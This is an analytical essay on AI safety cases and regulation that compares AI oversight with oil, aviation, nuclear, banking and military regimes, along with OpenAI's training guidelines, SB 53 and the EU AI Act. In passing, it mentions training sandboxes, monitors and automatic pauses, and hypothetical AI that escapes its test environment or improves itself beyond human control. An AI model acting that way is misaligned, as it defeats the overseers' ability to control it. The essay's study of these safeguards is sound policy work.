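Offshore oil companies adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, the night crew on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Escaping gas exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended requiring operators to identify their platforms' dangers themselves and show how they controlled them. Since 1992, British regulations have barred operators from running a platform until the regulator accepts their safety case.

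Britain's railways adopted safety cases in 1994, during privatisation. At first, the company that owned the tracks judged the train companies' safety cases, although it also earned money from their trains. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, the government gave that job to HSE.

A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer had completed a safety case less than two years earlier, and an independent adviser had supported it, but it had not dealt with this danger properly.

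Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they set out to document its safety rather than look for dangers. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. In his 2009 report, Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

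Hospitals have tried safety cases on a small scale. *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati et al., 2024) examined 13 that British clinical teams had written about their own work, and drew on 143 interviews. Staff often found it useful to search for hazards before anyone got hurt. But many of the hazards came from staffing, old computers or other problems that a ward team had no power to fix. There was also no regulator to accept or reject the safety case, as there is for an oil platform, so a team could report a serious danger without anyone being obliged to act on it.

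The NHS in England asks for two safety cases for health software. The supplier writes one about the product, and the hospital writes another about how its staff will use it. Our hospital would need both for its dosing adviser, and the second would have to cover the pharmacist's check, which the supplier doesn't control.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

AI companies first discussed safety cases mainly as a condition for releasing a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Full safety cases are still an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

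*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team writes a safety argument that covers how it trains the model to behave well, keeps it in a sandbox, and monitors it. Someone else then writes a "dissent report", in which they look for flaws in the argument and separately estimate the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review everything, and any one of them can veto the run.

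The guidelines also cover what happens once training begins. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it must investigate the cause and publish what it learned. By November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

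The design is thoughtful, and parts of it seem to address problems raised in the Nimrod report. The dissent report makes it somebody's job to doubt that the model is "safe anyway". The leader in charge of a run is also accountable for its safety case, and the company considers this in performance reviews. The pause is automatic, so it doesn't depend on a tired engineer deciding to interrupt an expensive run.

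### A method for writing the argument

OpenAI's guidelines mostly describe who does what, while *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how to argue that a system is safe. It breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two, and offers templates for common situations. Its example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

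Our hospital might claim that doctors who use the dosing adviser make serious errors no more often than doctors working alone. It would argue by comparing the two groups, and its evidence might be pharmacists' checks of 10,000 past prescriptions, with and without the adviser. Each part can fail separately. For example, the prescriptions might include too few children, or the doctors working alone might have been unusually careless.

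Lee and colleagues explain why AI needs different safety arguments from a nuclear plant. Engineers build a plant to a specification and know how its parts fail, which isn't true of a model. When there is no agreed right answer to test against, the developer has to argue that the system is "no worse than baseline", even if nobody ever certified the baseline as safe. A supplier may also change a model, perhaps without notice, after a hospital that rents it has finished its safety case.

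The templates should make such arguments easier to compare. They also make weak arguments easier to produce, because an author can fill in every box without good evidence. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case and that a registry keep the approved versions. These checks would help if the reviewers know enough to reject a bad case.

### What AI safety cases still lack

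In the earlier transfers, people could copy a form or a document in an afternoon. Building the training, authority and feedback that had made it work took far longer, and sometimes nobody tried. AI companies can likewise write documents that look like safety cases well before they have that training, authority and feedback.

Safety practices moved to AI often lack a clearly defined system to assess. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers begin by separating the system from its surroundings. They then specify its operating conditions, and usually consider its intended use rather than deliberate abuse. Unlike an oil platform, a general-purpose model doesn't stay in one place or have a known purpose, and its developer also has to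 worry about abuse.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, make a similar point about aviation. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft. They think that the organisations building applications will have to describe the surroundings, find the hazards and set the safety requirements. The model developer could help most by providing a few general claims that those organisations could rely on. OpenAI partly avoids this difficulty by focusing on training, where it controls the sandbox in which the model runs. But our hospital could learn nothing about doses from even a good argument that a model won't escape during training.

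AI teams also have little training. Nuclear and aviation engineers learn from decades of earlier cases and from colleagues who have reviewed many of them. AI teams don't yet share a vocabulary, and Lee and colleagues warn that two teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim". A dissent report is limited by its author's ability to find flaws, and few people have had much practice finding them in arguments about AI.

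Older industries also have better feedback. Investigators have traced aircraft accidents to particular steps in the safety process, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that the software met its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when people overlooked a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement, so engineers know which steps need the most scrutiny. OpenAI's promise to publish its investigations could help build a similar record for AI, but this will take years, and nobody wants to wait for the worst accidents to learn how to prevent them.

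The most serious gap may be the lack of outside authority. A British oil company cannot accept its own safety case, and the railways' experience suggests that a business partner is a poor substitute for a regulator. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the people with vetoes work for the company that wants to finish the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument, and outside assessors began work at OpenAI in November, but the guidelines don't give outsiders a veto.

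Much therefore depends on whether employees feel free to object. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they had acted within its working norms, and warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. The letter gives only their side, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss a safety researcher. But if their former colleagues are now afraid, it will be harder to find someone willing to write a blunt dissent report.

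In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that safety cases are the wrong way to decide how fast AI should advance. Westover says nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers will rely on loose judgement while companies press them to approve. Dangerous work would then continue "with a stamp of approval". Westover also objects that blocking a dangerous release comes too late, since someone could already have stolen the model or the methods behind it. As a stopgap, Westover prefers fixed limits, such as a rule against using any AI model in AI research until it is six months old.

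The worry about a stamp of approval is realistic, because the reviewers of the Nimrod's safety case missed the danger even though engineers had known the aircraft for decades. The objection about timing applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which can stop a model during training, although they wouldn't prevent theft by themselves. A safety case that fails is still useful if someone has to act on it. It can show a company, before the next training run starts, that it can't explain why the run is safe, which a capability score wouldn't show.

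Our hospital faces a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose it spends three months preparing a safety case for its dosing adviser, and the supplier replaces the model a week later. The hospital's evidence from 10,000 prescriptions is about the old model, even if the new one is better at almost everything. To keep its case valid, the hospital would need advance notice of the change, the right to keep using the old model while it tests the new one, and a staff member who knows which tests to repeat.

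## How do accountability and regulation change what a gate does?

A hospital can ask its AI supplier for advance notice of model changes, but the supplier doesn't have to agree. In older industries, the law usually settles such matters, including who has to show that something is safe, who may refuse permission, what triggers a new review and who pays if people get hurt. A capability threshold will work very differently as a licence condition than as a company's promise, even if the wording is identical.

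### Five regimes compared

The table compares five American regimes.

| Regime | Who must show safety? | Who may say no? | What triggers review? | Who pays after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The company that wants to run the plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | A licence application, or a change that could make accidents likelier or worse | The plant's insurers, then all reactor owners, up to a legal limit |
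| Aircraft | The manufacturer | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own engineers | A new design, or a significant change to an old one | Manufacturers and airlines |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer | The FDA | A medical purpose, a new purpose or a significant change | The manufacturer, hospital or doctor, and sometimes the patient |
| Bank models | The bank, even if it bought the model | The bank's own managers and reviewers, though supervisors can step in | The model's importance to the bank, and changes in its use or performance | The bank, and sometimes its customers |
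| Autonomous weapons | The part of the military that wants the weapon | Senior Pentagon officials | The weapon's ability to select and attack targets by itself | Mostly taxpayers or the victims |

A nuclear company has to analyse possible accidents and convince the NRC that it can control them before running a plant. After that, it can change the plant without NRC approval only if the change passes a list of tests. One test is that the change must not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. A similar rule would suit our hospital. The supplier could correct a spelling mistake on the screen without asking, but would need approval to replace the model behind it.

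If a reactor has an accident, its insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. Every company that owns a reactor then contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. This arrangement, which frontier AI companies don't have, gives reactor owners a financial reason to care about each other's safety.

The FDA's rules start from a product's intended use, so a start-up that sells dosing software built on a general-purpose model may have to answer, as the manufacturer, for a model it didn't train. If doctors instead ask a general chatbot about doses, the FDA may have no manufacturer to question, because the chatbot's developer never offered it for dosing.

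Approval can also change who pays when a product injures someone. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court decided that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device that passed the FDA's strictest review. Manufacturers don't get the same protection if they took the easier route of showing that their device was equivalent to one already on sale. The stricter gate can therefore leave an injured patient with more of the cost. If Congress created a licence for AI models, it would have to decide whether the licence protected developers from lawsuits, and developers would surely ask for that protection.

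The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, comes closest to a capability gate. Under the 2023 version, senior officials review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, both before development starts and before troops receive the weapon. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles. Software that only recommends targets generally doesn't need this review, because a person still makes the decision, even if that person has only seconds to check the recommendation. Civilians hurt in combat can rarely win compensation in American courts. The military can offer them condolence payments but doesn't have to.

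### Banks and the models they buy

Bank supervisors start from how a bank uses a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* considers a model's inherent risk, which depends on factors such as complexity, together with its purpose and how much of the bank's business depends on it. Similar models can therefore pose different risks at two banks, and even a sound model is risky if a bank misuses it. The bank also has to check models it buys, although the seller may keep the code and data secret.

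In April 2026, federal agencies issued new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, replacing a version from 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, lists the guidance's limits in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that lets a language model approve loans will find few specific answers in it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if the bank's poor control of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

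The OCC partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to ordinary AI, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI". In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests rating each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank hands over and how closely people supervise it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. A simple program that can start payments could then rank as riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents, whereas a capability gate would rank the advanced model as riskier.

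The OCC's framework gives examiners better questions to ask. It sets no new expectations for banks, according to a law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

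### When the manufacturer checks for the regulator

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new design meets the agency's safety rules. The FAA has far too few engineers to check everything, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' engineers to do part of the checking on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft well, but they work for the company that wants approval.

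The 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. After its early safety assessments, Boeing let the software move part of the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Some FAA staff who relied on those assessments didn't know about the change. By then the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off the software on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

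Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, with $500 million going to a fund for the victims' families. Congress had already changed the law to require the FAA to approve the individual engineers who do checks on its behalf, and to bar the manufacturer's managers from interfering with them.

The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX at every stage, but it didn't do so in time because Boeing knew more about the software than the FAA did. An AI regulator would probably have the same problem, especially with only the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order allows.

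In one respect, the AI companies' gates are weaker than delegated certification. After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the final approval of each new MAX before delivery. No American agency could do the same to an AI company, because the government never gave the company its authority over releases.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control called for in the accord. These layers closely resemble the "three lines of defence" that banks use to manage risk.

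| The accord | Closest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|
| Layer 1: internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | First line: the business units that take risks and have to manage them |
| Layer 2: an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix any problems | Second line: risk and compliance staff. Third line: internal auditors |
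| Layer 3: an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Outside auditors, who aren't one of the three lines |
| Layer 4: an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other layers | The board, which oversees all three lines |
| No equivalent | Government examiners |

The accord's second layer combines two jobs that banks keep apart. A bank's risk staff help to set limits and challenge the business units, while its internal auditors check whether everyone, including the risk staff, is doing their job properly. If one team at an AI company did both, it would be checking its own work. The accord's use of an outside evaluator partly offsets this problem, and a company can also set up two separate teams.

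The Federal Reserve's guidance includes a good test for any of these layers, called "effective challenge". A reviewer needs the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the problems fixed. Outside evaluators may well have the expertise. Their standing is less certain because, although the accord makes a board committee responsible for ensuring the company fixes problems, nobody outside the company can make the committee act.

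Several layers also give less protection if they all rely on the same information. Suppose each of the four layers, working independently, would catch 70% of serious flaws. Together they would miss about 0.8% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the other three rely only on the first layer's reports, they can't catch anything it missed, and the company still misses 30%.

The American bank Wells Fargo had three lines of defence when its staff, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, opened about two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2018 the Federal Reserve banned the bank from growing until it improved its management, and lifted the ban in 2025. If an AI company's four layers failed as badly, nobody could impose a similar penalty under the accord.

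The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that his adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start". In October the White House and some of the companies added a second voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) broadly welcomes it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

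### Evaluators inside the company

In the autumn, Amodei went beyond periodic audits and proposed that AI companies host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. His November essay lists five principles for a future law: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

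Outsiders have mostly tested models before release and without access to the developer's internal systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that such testing misses risks that depend on how a developer uses its models in-house. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear rules on whom evaluators should alert about a serious problem.

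Some regulators also work inside the companies they check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and bank examiners work year-round at the largest banks.

| | Resident nuclear inspector | Bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The plant must let inspectors in as a condition of its licence | By law, may examine all the bank's affairs and question staff under oath | None, apart from what the company agrees to |
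| Independence | Works for the government, and moves on after seven years at most | Works for the government, and faces limits on borrowing from banks under examination | Works for an outside organisation that the company selects |
| Access | Immediate, and equivalent to a regular employee's | Whatever the examination requires | "Employee-like" in the companies' pledges, but it varies |
| Sanctions | The NRC can fine the operator or shut the plant | Regulators can fine the bank, remove its managers or close it | Can publish criticism or leave, within the terms of the agreement |

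The pledges of "employee-like" access closely match the NRC's rules, which for decades have required plants to give its inspectors access equivalent to that of plant employees. A plant operator who locks out an inspector breaks the law, but an AI company that restricts an evaluator may only be breaking a promise.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a pledge similar to Anthropic's on September 12, and the company signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but judges that OpenAI has given less than it promised, because the arrangement does not amount to employee-level access. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo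 is one of the four assessors, so it is well placed to see the problem but also has a business interest in getting better terms.

Companies' control over who evaluates them probably threatens independence more than their funding does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency both get most of their budgets from fees on the companies they regulate, but a bank can't choose its examiner or stop paying one it dislikes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outsiders they select.

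A good contract could solve part of this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full control over what they write, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That will depend partly on what evaluators may publish, and Anthropic has already kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts.

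Legal powers don't guarantee good inspection either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, even though the NRC had inspectors on site. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for checks by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. Similarly, bank examiners had issued Silicon Valley Bank 31 warnings that were still unresolved when it collapsed in 2023.

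Governments can also weaken their inspectors. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. An embedded evaluator who publishes a blunt report could do more good than an examiner whose superiors discourage criticism, although only someone with legal power can stop a company that ignores the report.

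GovAI recommends starting with how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned. These are sensible priorities for a frontier laboratory, but an evaluator would learn little from them about how a hospital or an army uses the finished model.

### The strike on a school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

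Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

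We don't know whether Claude contributed to the deaths, so they don't prove that it failed. But Amodei's answer shows that an upstream gatekeeper may know little about what happens downstream, even months after one of the war's worst incidents.

If outdated intelligence caused the strike, a test of the model's abilities would probably not have prevented it. Someone with enough time has to check that the information about a building is current, and only the military could arrange that. The Pentagon's gate for autonomous weapons might not have applied, because a person approved the targets.

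The developer may also be unable to learn from such an incident. After an air crash, American investigators normally ask the manufacturer for technical help and publish their findings, so the manufacturer can correct other aircraft. When an army uses a model, military secrecy makes it much harder for the developer to learn what went wrong and correct it. Where secrecy is less strict, a developer could require its customers to report serious incidents. A hospital, for example, could report that a patient received the wrong dose without naming the patient.

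California's SB 53 doesn't close this gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. It also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

### What can California enforce?

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties are for companies that train models above its compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

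Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Banks have a tighter general deadline and must tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). SB 53 also covers only the most serious kinds of incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

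Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than 11 minutes, and bad publicity may worry it more than the fine. The law also doesn't let California stop the release of a model.

Still, the law makes a company's own gate enforceable, because a developer that ignores its published framework can now face a penalty. The developer may rewrite the framework, but it must publish and explain any significant change within 30 days. This should discourage developers from quietly weakening their frameworks. The risk of a penalty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the thresholds vague, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

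A state official who wants to enforce a company's framework may first have to work out what the company meant by its wording, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model with strong hacking abilities without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act alone for long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

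*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose how they did it and lets officials check their claims. The report calls this a critical first step, but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though that alone is a poor reason to dismiss the report's advice.

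New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York put its new AI office inside the department that regulates banks and insurers, so the office should have colleagues who know how to examine uncooperative companies.

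### One AI authority or many regulators?

In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. The licence would be a capability gate run by one national agency. The same year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable and received more than 1,400 comments. In its comment, Google opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advise each sector's regulators.

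Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published the most detailed recent outline of central standards in October 2026. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) proposes that NIST work with other federal agencies to write enforceable standards. These would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself or escapes from its test environment. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards. Open models would get specialised standards.

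One argument for a central authority is that few people know how to test frontier models. Suppose a good test of a model's hacking ability needs 15 specialists. If twelve sector regulators each ran this test on the same model, they would need 180 specialists from the same small pool. One central team could run it for all of them. A central authority could also act before a model's release and watch for common-cause failures across sectors.

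Sector regulators already know their fields and have power over the organisations that use the model. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that bank examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. A new authority would need years to learn what examiners know about banking. Britain chose this approach in 2023, when its government asked existing regulators to apply five common principles instead of creating an AI regulator.

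If a central authority makes a mistake, every sector suffers. It might set its threshold too high under pressure from companies, or too low after a frightening incident, and a hospital regulator would have little chance to correct the error. With several regulators, one can learn from another's mistakes. But developers would have a harder time if twelve agencies asked for different tests of the same model.

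People who want a single national rulebook don't necessarily want a new national regulator. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a Cato Institute response to Cantwell's framework, Londono accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it unifies the rules and overrides state laws, because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That is a good argument against fifty different versions of SB 53, but it doesn't show that the same agency should oversee hospitals and banks. The White House wants to override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory body, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

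A Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a compromise bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The time limit would let Congress restore the states' role if the federal rules proved disappointing, but states would be unable to produce new evidence during three years of very fast progress.

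California's experience so far partly supports each side. SB 53 shows that a government can impose common duties on frontier developers without sorting their customers into sectors. But most of those duties concern disclosure, so the law is weak evidence on whether a central authority could decide well which models to release. The law has also been enforced for less than a year, and nobody can yet tell how many incidents it has prevented.

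A more immediate weakness of relying on sector regulators is that they may choose not to act. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance, while a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. The OCC's November framework covers agents but does not require banks to do anything new.

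A bank that lets an AI agent approve loans might not be covered by either system. Cantwell wants human oversight of consequential AI, but the pre-release audit would not measure how often this bank's agent wrongly rejects applicants. The bank's supervisor would have to ask about that and be willing to act on the answer.

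## Which designs combine a common gate with sector rules?

The European Union's AI Act would regulate a bank's loan agent through duties on the model's developer and separate duties on the bank and its software supplier, whereas American rules might not cover the agent. Other designs grade each system on several scales, give vetted users more access, or approve a model under conditions that each buyer must meet.

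The companies' own frameworks leave some room for local differences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable depends partly on where people will use the model. A developer rarely knows enough about a hospital or a control room to judge that well, so the designs below assign part of the judgment to someone else.

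### Two tracks in the European Union

| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | A use on the Act's list, or a safety role in a product that needs outside assessment |
| Who has duties | The model's developer | The supplier of the finished system, and the organisation that uses it |
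| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Supplier: manage risks, check data, state the system's accuracy. User: follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system |
| Main enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | National authorities |
| Start date | August 2025 for new models | December 2027 or August 2028 |

A developer whose model reaches the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 businesses registered there have access to the model. Few other rules measure how widely organisations rely on a model, though this reliance matters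 for common-cause failures.

On the other track, the bank's model is high-risk if it assesses whether individuals are creditworthy, but not if it assesses companies. The hospital's dosing adviser would normally qualify as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The grid's planner is harder to classify. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a "safety component" in supplying electricity, but the operator could argue that software for planning routine work isn't one.

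Information mostly flows downstream. The developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The supplier of a high-risk system must then tell the hospital how accurate it is. This would help the hospital choose between our two dosing models, although the Act sets no minimum accuracy. In the other direction, the bank must report serious incidents to its supplier and the authorities. But the Act doesn't clearly require the supplier to tell the model's developer, who may be the only one able to fix a flaw in the model for everyone who uses it.

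The Act also covers some users who change a system's purpose. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a dosing adviser can take on the supplier's duties, so somebody is responsible even if the chatbot's developer never offered it for dosing. The Act covers fine-tuning less well. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Removing a model's safety training can take less than $200 of compute, which is far below that limit.

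The high-risk duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for listed uses such as credit scoring moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A compute threshold is a single number, but someone has to work out what "accurate enough" means for each kind of use. Until the duties apply, European banks and hospitals have the common gate and their older sector laws, without most of the AI rules meant to connect them.

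### Several scales, with the strictest one deciding

Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts every AI system in one of three tiers. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and anyone may use or download them. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, and their users may have to register and prove their identity. Tier 3 is for the most capable and consequential systems. Only vetted organisations get access, all their use is recorded, and nobody may publish the weights.

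Assessors rate a system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its domain, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, use and safety)

The ratings in this table are illustrative.

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Domain | Use and safety | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that teaches students to program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
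| Model that drafts loan decisions for a bank officer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same model, approving loans by itself | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Small model that checks switching plans for missing signatures | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rule suits the bank, whose two uses of the model get different tiers, but it works badly for the signature checker. The checker is simple and can't operate any equipment, yet it gets the same tier as a frontier model because it belongs to a grid control room. The grid operator would need vetted access to a program that might run on an old laptop. Restricting the operator's copy also achieves nothing if students can already download the same model.

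Taking the maximum also makes over-classification common. Suppose a system belongs in Tier 1, and each of its four ratings has an independent 10% chance of being too high. A single high error is enough to put the system in a stricter tier, and the chance of at least one is 34% (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>). The rule is better at avoiding under-classification. If a system deserves a 3 on two scales, it is under-classified only if both ratings are too low. If each has an independent 10% chance of being too low, that happens 1% of the time.

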